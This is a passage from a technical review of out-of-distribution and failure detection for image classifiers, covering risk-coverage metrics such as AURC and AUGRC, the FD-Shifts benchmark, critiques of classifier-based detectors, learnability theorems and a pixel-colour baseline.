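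Those measures also mix calibration with ranking. A score is calibrated if the classifier is right on 80% of the inputs that score 0.8, and it ranks well if correct answers score higher than wrong ones. If a classifier is right 75% of the time, a detector that gave every input a score of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for flagging errors. Jaeger and colleagues therefore require a single standard measure that works for any confidence score and accounts for the scoring method's effect on the classifier.

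Jaeger and colleagues also object that the tests cover too narrow a range of failures. OOD researchers test almost only on new categories, and the other fields mostly test on images from the same source as the training data. Both largely leave out the shifts in between, such as corrupted images and images from new hospitals, camera sites or breeds, all of which cause errors in practice. Jaeger and colleagues call the term "near-OOD" misleading because a blurred ape is nearer to the training data than a meerkat is. They require tests to cover a varied set of realistic shifts, like those researchers already use to test whether classifiers are robust.

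The remaining pitfall is the outlier label itself. They say that if the aim is to catch a classifier's mistakes, the test should use its actual mistakes. But they accept the outlier label for anomaly detection where no classification task exists, such as a search for odd items in unlabelled data.

### Risk, coverage and the area under the curve

Proponents of this view recommend a measure from selective classification. Coverage is the share of inputs that a detector accepts at a given threshold, and risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk, and the risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the general definition, in which risk can be any kind of loss, so serious mistakes can count for more than minor ones.

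AURC, the area under this curve, is the average risk over all thresholds. For *N* test inputs ranked from most to least confident, let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the classifier got the input at rank *i* wrong and 0 if it got it right. Then

R_k = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k) / k and AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

R_k is the error rate when the detector accepts only the *k* most confident answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of confidence and feature distance as warning signals, uses R_k and averages over random orderings when several inputs have the same score.

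If a classifier gets two of five inputs wrong, one detector might rank the errors third and fifth, and another might rank them fourth and fifth.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Risk, errors at ranks 3 and 5 | Risk, errors at ranks 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| **Average (AURC)** | | **0.197** | **0.130** |

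Lower is better, so the detector that puts both errors last wins. It has the best ranking possible and still scores 0.13, because at high coverage there is no way to avoid accepting some of the errors. (The code that Jaeger and colleagues published joins the points of the curve with straight lines and gives 0.157 and 0.09 for these two cases. The order is the same, but figures from different programs don't mix, at least on small test sets.)

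The usual ranking measure for failure detection is an AUROC that compares the classifier's correct answers with its wrong ones, instead of ID inputs with OOD inputs. Many scoring methods change how the classifier trains, and a method that makes the classifier worse can look better on a pure ranking measure. Jaeger and colleagues therefore regard it as a strength that the best possible AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy.

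Suppose a different training method produces a classifier that gets only one of the five inputs wrong, at rank 4. Three of the four correct answers score higher than the error, so the failure AUROC is 0.75. The classifier with errors at ranks 4 and 5 has a perfect failure AUROC of 1, although it makes twice as many mistakes. AURC, where lower is better, favors the classifier with one error, at 0.09 against 0.13. Someone who relies on the accepted answers would surely prefer that classifier too.

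Failure AUROC and AURC can rank the same two methods differently, as they did with ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability the classifier assigns to the correct category. The original paper reported that ConfidNet beat a method based on Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the softmax outputs. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-100 by failure AUROC, with 88.9% for ConfidNet and 87.5% for the dropout method. But the averaging also raised the classifier's accuracy, to 75.5% against 73.3%, and the dropout method had the better AURC, at 67.0 against 72.7 (multiplied by 1,000, lower is better).

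Some later researchers want to remove the classifier's accuracy from the metric again. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) follows the same testing protocol but reports the excess AURC, which is AURC minus the best value possible for that classifier's error rate. In the example above, that would be 0.067 for the detector with errors at ranks 3 and 5, and zero for the one with errors at ranks 4 and 5. Excess AURC makes sense for comparing scores across networks of different accuracy. Its drawback for choosing a whole system is that it discards accuracy, which made the difference for ConfidNet.

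*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, showed that AURC gives too much weight to the few errors to which the detector assigns the highest confidence. With one error among five inputs, moving that error from rank 1 (most confident) to rank 2 lowers AURC by 0.20, from 0.457 to 0.257, while moving it from rank 4 to rank 5 lowers it by only 0.05. This happens because AURC averages the error rates from accepting the top input, the top two, and so on, and an error at rank 1 raises all of these rates, including the first, which becomes 100%.

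They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of by the number of accepted ones. Each step down the ranking then lowers the measure by the same amount, 0.04 in this example. For ordinary right-or-wrong errors the new measure, AUGRC, works out as

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²,

where AUROC_f is the failure AUROC and acc is the accuracy. Improving either one always improves the result, which is not true of AURC. On CIFAR-10, AURC preferred a score that had both lower accuracy and a worse ranking than its competitor. The competitor had 446 errors in total, and a handful at the top of its ranking did the damage. The images behind such confident errors were often ambiguous or had wrong labels, so a classifier can lose on AURC because it disagreed with a bad label.

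### The FD-Shifts study

Jaeger and colleagues put their requirements into practice in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. It uses six image datasets: photographs from wildlife camera traps (iWildCam), tissue slides from several hospitals (CAMELYON), 13 broad groups of ImageNet categories (BREEDS), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and house numbers (SVHN). The tests cover

- ordinary test images from the same source as the training data;
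- 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths;
- new conditions or new sub-types within known categories, such as another hospital or an unseen breed;
- new categories, which come either from another dataset or from classes held out of training.

On each dataset, they trained convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and vision transformers that had already been trained on ImageNet. For the convolutional networks, they compared twelve scores from all four research fields, including MSP, the maximum logit, several versions of Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, and Deep Gamblers, which trains a classifier to assign some probability to abstaining when it is unsure. For the transformers, they tested nine scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, then reported as the state of the art for OOD detection with such networks.

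No published method beat the plain softmax scores across the whole range. The table gives some of the transformer's results as AURC × 1,000, where lower is better.

| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, ordinary test images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| Camera traps, new locations | 70.6 | 88.4 | 170 |
| ImageNet groups, unseen sub-types | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
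| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new categories | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers, with CIFAR-100 as new categories | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

MSP does better wherever the categories are familiar, by a wide margin on the camera traps. The OOD methods do better on the two tests with new categories, the kind researchers designed them on. The gaps on those two tests look small because even a perfect ranking would score about 189 on the CIFAR-100 test, where 55% of the inputs are errors, and about 47 on the house numbers, where 29% are. Measured from those floors, the Mahalanobis distance has a clear lead. Yang and colleagues later traced the newer detectors' losses on familiar categories to their rejection of correctly classified images whose appearance has changed.

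The claim that softmax is best needs some care. Jaeger and colleagues count both plain MSP and its dropout-averaged version as softmax baselines, and the better of the two varies. On tissue from a new hospital, the transformer scored 62.5 with plain MSP and 304 with the averaged version (lower is better), alongside a drop in accuracy from 83.4% to 60.5%. On ordinary tissue images with the convolutional network, the reservation score of Deep Gamblers reached 4.08, well ahead of MSP at 10.1. The claim holds up as a statement about generality, but it doesn't follow that MSP is the right choice for every dataset.

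They also found that rounding may have led earlier studies to underrate MSP. Confident networks produce large logits, and the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of the resulting probabilities to exactly 1. MSP then gives all those inputs the same top score and can't rank them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, rounding errors affected 82% of the test images. Switching to 64 bits raised MSP's failure AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9% without any change to the classifier. If a paper reports a narrow win over MSP on a modern network at 32 bits, the win might be due to rounding error.

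### Why some errors drop out of the new-category tests

Although FD-Shifts argues that detectors should find the classifier's errors, its test on new categories leaves out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. The ordinary OOD test rewards a detector for accepting these images, which is perverse if the aim is to catch errors. But if the test rewarded detectors for flagging them, the result would partly measure how well they find ordinary mistakes, and this test is meant to measure how well they find new categories. Jaeger and colleagues found that leaving these images out changed the ranking of detectors considerably.

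The classifier's accuracy still affects the result, because the test keeps only the ID images that the classifier gets right. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the test starts with 9,000 ID images and adds 10,000 images from CIFAR-10. The convolutional network gets 75.1% of the ID images right, so about 6,760 remain and correct answers make up 40.3% of the test. The transformer gets 91.6% right, so about 8,240 remain and the share is 45.2%. If the two rankings are equally good, the transformer has a lower AURC because its share of correct answers is larger.

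This is a sensible way to isolate one ability, but it gives up some of the realism that motivated the study. In a clinic, new diseases appear alongside the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and nobody removes those mistakes beforehand.

### How much a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues, who work on safety monitors for systems such as drones and self-driving cars, independently reached the same view. They call the inputs that a model classifies correctly its scope, and argue that a monitor should flag whatever is out of model scope. To find out how well OOD detection can substitute for this, they asked what would happen if OOD detection were perfect.

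They could simulate a perfect OOD detector, which accepts every ID image and rejects every OOD image, because the test labels show which images are ID. They ran it on 27 OOD datasets with two network designs and counted how many of the classifier's errors it caught. In the 18 tests with new categories, the median share caught was below 93%, and the errors it missed were all on images from known categories. The detector did worse on images that had been blurred, pixelated or changed in brightness, and on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network. It also rejected many of these images that the network had classified correctly.

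The 7% is probably an underestimate of the problem for most deployments, because new categories made up a large part of these tests. If a classifier with 95% accuracy on known categories sees 10,000 images of them and 100 images of new ones, it makes 500 mistakes on the known categories and gets all 100 new images wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches only those 100, which is 17% of the errors.

They also compared six real monitors on all 54 combinations of dataset and network, and the ranking depended on which of the two labels they used. Outside-the-Box, which draws a box around the training features and flags anything beyond it, was clearly the most cautious monitor at catching errors but not at catching OOD images. Their analysis also led them to try fitting monitors only on training images that the network classifies correctly. A ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, misclassified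 127 of its own 50,000 training images, so a monitor fitted on all of them learns to treat some errors as normal. Fitting Outside-the-Box on only the correctly classified images raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with a very small loss of precision.

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) uses the error label to settle a dispute among OOD researchers over whether a detector should accept or reject images with a covariate shift, such as sketches of known objects. Averly and Chao point out that rejecting all the sketches makes sense for a classifier that always gets them wrong, and accepting them all makes sense for one that never does. Real classifiers get some sketches right and others wrong, so the detector should accept only the ones that its own classifier gets right.

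They tested a range of ImageNet classifiers and detection methods. MSP did well on misclassified images of known categories, whether or not the images' appearance had changed, and often beat more advanced methods. Other methods could be better at detecting new categories, and the best one depended partly on the classifier. Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, they report results for each group of inputs separately. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images instead of 95% of all ID images. Since misclassified images tend to have low scores, this allows a higher threshold, which rejects more images of new categories while still accepting 95% of the correctly classified ones.

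### Later work with newer models

Researchers have adopted the error label most readily in safety engineering. *Can We Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds for monitors, uses it to avoid having to define OOD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that use cameras to land, calls OOD detection a rough proxy for model errors at best. It widens the scope from inputs the model gets exactly right to those on which it is acceptably accurate. That change seems necessary for a system that estimates a position, because its answers are never exactly right.

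The finding about MSP is still accepted, at least as conventional wisdom. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites it as the state of knowledge before turning to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* calls MSP the canonical baseline. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), which covers action recognition from several kinds of input at once, changes how the model is trained but uses MSP as the confidence score. It reports AURC, failure AUROC, a false positive rate and accuracy, so a reader can see whether a gain comes from making fewer mistakes or from detecting them better.

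*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that elaborate scores rarely detect failures better than simple ones. It also cites a benchmark of medical image classifiers under distribution shift in which no single score was best everywhere. This is a weaker conclusion than "softmax is best", and it fits the tissue results in FD-Shifts.

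Citing a result repeatedly supports it less than testing it again. The original FD-Shifts comparison used fairly small convolutional networks and one size of vision transformer. CLIP has no last layer trained on the categories. It computes its logits from the similarity between an image and a text for each category, so a conclusion about ordinary softmax outputs may not apply to it. The method rankings also depend on the measure. When Traub and colleagues reran FD-Shifts with AUGRC in place of AURC, the top three of the 13 scoring methods changed on five of the six datasets.

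### A test set that changes with the model

The main practical objection to the error label is that it depends on the classifier. Guérin and colleagues acknowledge that a different network has a different scope, and so a different perfect monitor. On the 9,000 ordinary CIFAR-100 test images in FD-Shifts, the convolutional network makes about 2,240 errors for a detector to find, and the transformer makes about 760. A benchmark with outlier labels can publish one fixed list of ID and OOD images, so all detectors are at least tested on the same task.

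Jaeger and colleagues address this by keeping the network design and training the same for every score they compare, as far as the methods allow. This works within one study, but it helps less when two papers report AURC for different networks, because the better network may get the better AURC even with the worse detector. Averly and Chao would say that the result should depend on the classifier, since its owner needs a detector for that classifier. They are right about the owner, but a researcher who wants to know whether a new scoring rule is good in general has to test it on many classifiers, which takes more work than using a fixed list.

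The error label is also less clear-cut than its supporters suggest, because it assumes that every input has a known correct answer. Guérin and colleagues call their definition unambiguous, yet they show a CIFAR-10 dog brightened so heavily that they ask whether it is still a dog. Someone also has to decide whether a cat has a correct label for the previous section's classifier, whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". Some of the uncertainty about which inputs are out-of-distribution therefore remains as uncertainty about which answers are correct, though most images of known categories cause no trouble.

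A classifier with no label for meerkats is wrong about every meerkat, so a detector should flag them whether its goal is to find new categories or the classifier's errors. The two goals differ on familiar categories, where the better choice depends on what happens after the flag. A museum looking for new moths doesn't want misclassified known species flagged, but a hospital wants to see its classifier's mistakes on known diseases as much as it wants to see new diseases, since a doctor will look at either.

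Even the hospital may want separate figures for ordinary mistakes and for cases of diseases absent from the classifier's training data. Suppose a test contains 90 ordinary mistakes and 10 cases of such a disease. A detector that flagged 85 of the mistakes and none of the disease cases would catch 85% of all errors, but that figure would not show that it had missed all ten patients.

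## The view that classifier-based detectors answer a different question

Detecting unseen categories and detecting classifier errors both rely on a trained classifier's outputs containing the information a detector needs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) dispute this for unseen categories in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that separate the two. Those features can show that a new picture is unusual among cats and dogs, and the classifier's probabilities can show that the choice between the two labels is close. Li and colleagues argue that neither is evidence that the picture came from a different distribution. An airplane might share whatever features distinguish dogs from cats, and the classifier would then confidently call it a dog.

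Proponents of this view argue that a network trained only on trucks and cars never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, and that a scoring rule applied afterwards can't supply what the network didn't learn. They don't claim that detecting dogs is hard in itself, since dogs look nothing like trucks or cars.

### A dog with a cat's features

Suppose a network sorts pictures into cats, airplanes and trucks, and its last layer uses two features, "fur" and "wings". Cats average (4, 0), airplanes (0, 4) and trucks (0, 0). The "cat" logit is twice the fur value, the "airplane" logit is twice the wings value, and the "truck" logit is always 4. The distance from a picture to a class average is the ordinary straight-line distance, a simplification of the Mahalanobis score.

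| Picture | Features (fur, wings) | Distance to nearest category average | MSP | Unseen category? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 4, 0 | 0 | 0.98 | No |
| Cat sitting on a truck | 2, 0 | 2 | 0.50 | No |
| Dog | 4, 0 | 0 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Bat | 4, 4 | 4 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Musk ox | 8, 0 | 4 | 1.00 | Yes |

A detector that flags distances above 3 catches the bat and the musk ox and accepts both cats. A detector that flags MSP below 0.7 catches the bat but also flags the cat on the truck. It accepts the musk ox because its fur raises the probability of "cat".

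Both detectors accept the dog, as would any other detector that uses only these two features, because the dog and the typical cat have identical values for them. Flagging the dog would require another feature, such as muzzle shape, which the network did not need to learn.

Li and colleagues got nearly the same result with real images. They trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. Its features for dogs almost completely overlapped its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known categories with an AUROC of 0.537.

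### Two sources of error in the features

Li and colleagues tested how far this problem extends to larger networks, using two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. Their OOD data were textures, iNaturalist photographs and ImageNet-OOD, the test set by Yang and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier, which they call the Oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images, and tested it on other images from the same sources. Real detectors don't have OOD images in advance, so the Oracle's AUROC estimates the best that any score based on those features could do. The Oracle couldn't cleanly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data, and Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible error.

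The Mahalanobis score fell further short than the Oracle did. It combines hundreds of feature directions, many of them unrelated to the difference between ImageNet and a particular outside dataset. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, on the ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the reducible gap.

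However, selecting the directions needed OOD images, and the selection didn't transfer across OOD datasets. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs worse.

Irrelevant directions may be the larger problem in practice. *Decodable but Not Detectable*, a single-author study written to correct a data leak, examined how networks respond when parts of them are switched off. Across 19 settings without the leak, a classifier trained with OOD labels used these responses to separate ID from OOD inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted on ID data alone matched it. In such cases the responses contain the information needed to detect OOD inputs, but ID data doesn't show which directions carry it.

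### Two sources of error in the logits

The network computes its logits from the features, so MSP and energy also fail on a dog that looks like a cat in feature space. Li and colleagues identify two further errors specific to these scores.

A classifier can be uncertain about known images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, and the classifier spreads its probability over several labels even though the photographs come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6.

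Classifiers can also assign high confidence to out-of-distribution images. On the "striped" class of the textures dataset, all the logit-based scores performed close to chance. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%.

They found similar failures in text. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had an FPR@95 of about 95% on sentence pairs from SNLI and 83% to 88% on pairs from QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence for their case because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. The two differ in genre, since SNLI consists of image captions and the training data covered many genres. By Ahmed and Courville's standard that difference is irrelevant, and accepting the pairs is correct as long as the model still labels them correctly.

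Whether a detector should flag photographs with several objects also depends on its purpose. Someone who wants warnings about likely mistakes may find these flags useful, because the classifier could easily pick the wrong object. Jaeger and colleagues would therefore have less reason to object to MSP here than a museum looking only for new species. The dog with a cat's features is a problem for both, since the classifier is wrong and the detector gives no warning.

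### Why the usual repairs fall short

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies.

They added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. The sum beat either score alone on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores fail where the features of known and unseen categories coincide.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, given limited data. Researchers often estimate it from disagreement within an ensemble of networks. It shrinks as training data accumulates, so with unlimited pictures of cats, airplanes and trucks it would vanish, even though a picture of a dog would still be out of distribution. In a small experiment with three categories, Li and colleagues found that an ensemble got worse at detection as they added in-distribution (ID) data, until it performed little better than a single network.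 Real networks may be far from the unlimited-data limit, so the estimates can still help, but more ID data should make them less useful.

Outlier exposure adds images from outside the known categories to the training set and trains the network to assign equal probability to every known category for those images. In a CIFAR-10 network, this improved detection of most unseen categories but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known categories whose appearance had changed.

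**Adding an "other" category.** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The largest network tested, a DINOv2 vision transformer trained without labels on internet-scale data, still had an Oracle error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. At every network size, the best of six detection scores performed worse than the Oracle.

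They also considered generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the ID distribution. Even a perfect estimate doesn't determine whether the input is OOD, because that depends on the ratio p(*x* | OOD) / p(*x* | ID), and the numerator is unknown. In their one-dimensional example, ID values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its true ID density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly places the ID curve far to the left assigns higher density to smaller values and reaches 0.921, the best possible score. If the OOD values were centred on −2 instead, the same model would get 0.079.

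### Which differences a classifier can register

Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, try to define in advance which unseen categories a classifier could detect. In the simplest case, each known category is a round Gaussian cloud with average μ_i, and the classifier is linear. The Semantic Difference Space is the set of directions spanned by the differences between averages:

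S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}.

A direction in which all the categories have the same average doesn't help to tell them apart, so weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, shrinks the classifier's weights in that direction towards zero. Long and colleagues prove that, after training converges, two groups of inputs with the same spread produce identical outputs if their averages differ only in such directions. A linear classifier with *k* categories has at most *k* − 1 useful directions, so one for cats, airplanes and trucks has at most two.

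The proof assumes balanced categories and a particular relation between weights and inputs. A second theorem covers nonlinear models, but it assumes independent input factors and other conditions that real images don't meet. Long and colleagues call this theorem a conceptual extension of the linear result. The evidence for applying the idea to deep networks therefore comes from experiments.

They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with different labels and tested them on the same kinds of unseen categories. The table gives the AUROC of MSP in percent.

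| Training labels | Unseen categories | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dog breeds, each its own category | 26 other breeds | 74.0 |
| The same breeds merged into "dog", plus 99 other categories | 26 other breeds | 51.4 |
| 300 kinds of object | 50 other kinds of object | 75.1 |
| 5 picture styles, such as painting or photograph | 50 other kinds of object | 51.4 |

The comparison between objects and picture styles is cleaner because only the labels of the training pictures changed. In both comparisons, the choice of labels mattered far more than the choice among 15 detection methods, nearly all of which performed close to chance when the labels didn't match the test.

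Long and colleagues conclude that an unseen dog breed is a fair test for an ImageNet classifier, which must tell many breeds apart, but not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only one dog category. When they merged ImageNet's categories into broader ones, detection got worse overall, so an operator may improve detection by training on finer labels than the application needs.

### A probe for sorting benchmarks

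To check existing benchmarks, Long and colleagues use a separability probe that works like the Oracle. They freeze a trained network, fit a linear classifier on the features of half the OOD images and an equal number of ID images, and measure its AUROC. They then compare this AUROC with that of the best of ten post-hoc detectors. The results below, in percent, are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K.

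| OOD dataset | Probe | Best detector | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 99.8 | 97.9 | 1.9 |
| Textures | 99.3 | 97.5 | 1.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1 | 93.8 | 3.3 |
| NINCO | 93.6 | 85.2 | 8.4 |
| SSB-hard | 96.8 | 77.2 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 98.7 | 86.2 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 96.4 | 88.5 | 7.9 |

Long and colleagues consider iNaturalist and Textures too easy. Strong detectors all score close to the maximum on them, so the two datasets are useful as a basic check but hardly help to rank methods. They consider SSB-hard the most worthwhile dataset because detectors separate it poorly from ImageNet even though the network's features separate it well. SSB-hard consists of unseen categories chosen to resemble ImageNet's.

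ImageNet-V2 is the only dataset in the table that is nearly undetectable, and it contains new photographs of the same 1,000 categories. A detector of unseen categories should accept these photographs, so a low score is the desired result. The clear cases of undetectable unseen categories are the ones Long and colleagues built, such as new breeds shown to a network that has a single "dog" label.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are harder to reconcile with the theory. They contain corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known categories, which should differ from the training data mostly in directions the classifier ignores, yet the probe detects them easily. Long and colleagues suggest that unintended factors may have entered the Semantic Difference Space during training. They may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if any detectable difference is counted as part of the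 space after the fact.

These two datasets also show a limit of the probe. It can separate datasets by any cue in the features, including blur or drawing style, so a high score doesn't prove that the features represent the new categories. The probe's score isn't a strict upper limit either, since replacing the probe with a small nonlinear network raised the NINCO score from 93.6% to 96.2%. Fitting the linear probe with only 10% of the OOD images gave 89.9%. The datasets' order of difficulty changed little, so the probe is better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much error is irreducible.

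### What the learnability theorems rule out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang et al. (2024) study the broader question of whether any algorithm that trains only on ID data can have a performance guarantee. They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm gets ever closer to the best result its family of models allows as the ID training data grows, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every combination of ID and OOD data under consideration.

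"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that no algorithm can meet this standard for any non-trivial family of models if every combination of ID and OOD distributions is possible, including those where the same input could come from either source. The right decision on a shared input depends on how often each source produces it, and the ID data contains no information about the OOD source.

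Ruling out such overlap doesn't remove the problem. Detection is still not learnable if three things hold:

- the family of models has a finite VC dimension, a measure of capacity equal to the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way;
- some model in the family accepts infinitely many inputs;
- for every input, some model in the family rejects it.

Roughly speaking, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and OOD inputs could fall in any of them. Neural networks normally have a finite VC dimension, which is enough for a generalization guarantee in ordinary supervised learning.

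A similar theorem covers AUROC. If *d* is the capacity of a family of scoring functions that can rank any single input last, learning fails once there are at least (28*d* + 14) log(14*d* + 7) possible inputs. For a capacity of one million, this threshold is below a billion, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10.

The theorems don't rule out success on narrower problems. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single model can be nearly optimal on both the ID data and every OOD source considered. Fang and colleagues say detection can work in the far-OOD case, where images clearly differ from the training data in content and style. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere, which is consistent with OpenOOD's finding that no method is best on every benchmark.

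"Not learnable" means that no guarantee covers all cases at once, but a detector could still do well on the inputs that a particular clinic receives. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under non-uniform guarantees, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case.

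### How much of the argument survives

A score can be informative even if it measures the wrong quantity. Unseen categories often produce unusual features or uncertain predictions, and MSP did well enough on the moths from neighbouring regions to help a biologist sort thousands of pictures. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes get reasonable results, but they show that success on one set of unseen categories is a poor basis for expecting success on another.

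Pretraining is a more serious reply, because it gives a network features that the final labels wouldn't have produced. On ImageNet-OOD, MSP's FPR@95 fell from 77.4% with a ResNet-50 to 56.2% with the large DINOv2 network. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally helps. But MSP with the DINOv2 network still accepted more than half of the unseen images, which is a poor result.

Pretraining data is a simpler explanation for some of the gain. Several of the best networks in their comparison had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come, and their AUROC rose sharply with almost no change in accuracy. A shop that wants to detect products outside its catalogue can fairly use that advantage, but a biologist looking for undescribed species can't, because no pretraining set contains labelled pictures of them.

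### Consequences for benchmarks

If the argument is right, the training labels and the pretraining data are part of the benchmark. The same OOD images test something different for a network trained to distinguish 100 dog breeds than for one trained with the single label "dog", and something different again for a network that has already trained on the supposedly unseen categories. A benchmark should therefore hold both constant or report results separately for each combination.

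A benchmark should also report the probe's AUROC next to the detector's, for the same network. On SSB-hard, the best detector scores 77.2% and the probe 96.8%, so a better scoring rule could still improve detection a lot. When both are low, a better scoring rule won't help much, and the network needs different features. The probe's OOD images should not be used to design or tune the detector, because the probe is only a reference point. The benchmark should report results separately for several outside datasets, because feature directions that help with one can hurt with another.

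Long and colleagues would choose OOD samples that differ from the training data mainly within the Semantic Difference Space. This makes the comparison of scoring rules fairer, but it could hide a danger from users. If a clinic's classifier has a single label for "pneumonia" but the clinic needs to detect a new kind of pneumonia, a test without such cases would overstate how well the detector works there. The test should include those cases and report a probe score alongside them, so that the clinic can tell whether to look for a better detector or retrain the classifier with finer labels.

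## Changes of appearance that leave the category unchanged

A drawing of a dog, a foggy photograph of a dog and a photograph of a dog turned on its side all show a dog. Changes like these are covariate shifts, and views on what a detector is for differ most over them. Ahmed and Courville want a detector to accept all three pictures, while Jaeger and colleagues want it to flag only the pictures that its classifier gets wrong. The two positions therefore differ only when the classifier fails to recognise the dog.

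A test that takes its ID images from one dataset and its OOD images from another fits neither view. A detector can score well on it by reacting to any difference between the datasets, including accidental ones such as resolution or file processing.

### A detector that reads only pixel colours

Ahmed and Courville built a detector without a neural network to find out how little information is needed to pass the standard CIFAR-10 tests. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (bell curves) to the pixel values of the training images, one colour channel at a time. The score of a new image is the likelihood of its pixel values under this model, which does not represent edges, shapes or objects.

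| Test for a CIFAR-10 detector | Average precision, % | Random detector, % |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8 | about 50 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0 | about 50 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1 | about 50 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8 | about 50 |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2 | about 50 |
| Hold-out-class test, average of ten rounds | 11.2 | 10 |

On four of the five dataset pairs, this model did about as well as the published detectors of the time. On the hold-out-class test, which uses a single collection of images, it did barely better than guessing and far worse than MSP.

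The failure on the cropped LSUN pictures has a simple explanation. Most of them are small patches of a scene with nearly uniform colour. Suppose, to simplify, that pixel values in CIFAR-10 follow a single Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood of a value *x* is then

−log(σ√(2π)) − (*x* − μ)² / (2σ²).

The subtracted term on the right averages 1/2 for a typical CIFAR-10 picture and 1/8 for a picture with the same mean but half the spread. The plainer picture therefore scores 0.375 higher per value, or about 1,150 higher over the 3,072 values in a small colour image, so the model ranks it as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own pictures. Ahmed and Courville then tried an even cruder rule for these crops, measuring only how much edge detail a picture contains, and got an average precision of about 87.5%.

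A near-perfect score on these pairs is not evidence that a detector has found an unseen category, because a method with no information about categories also gets one. This does not prove that MSP or ODIN relies on pixel colours.

### CIFAR dogs and ImageNet dogs

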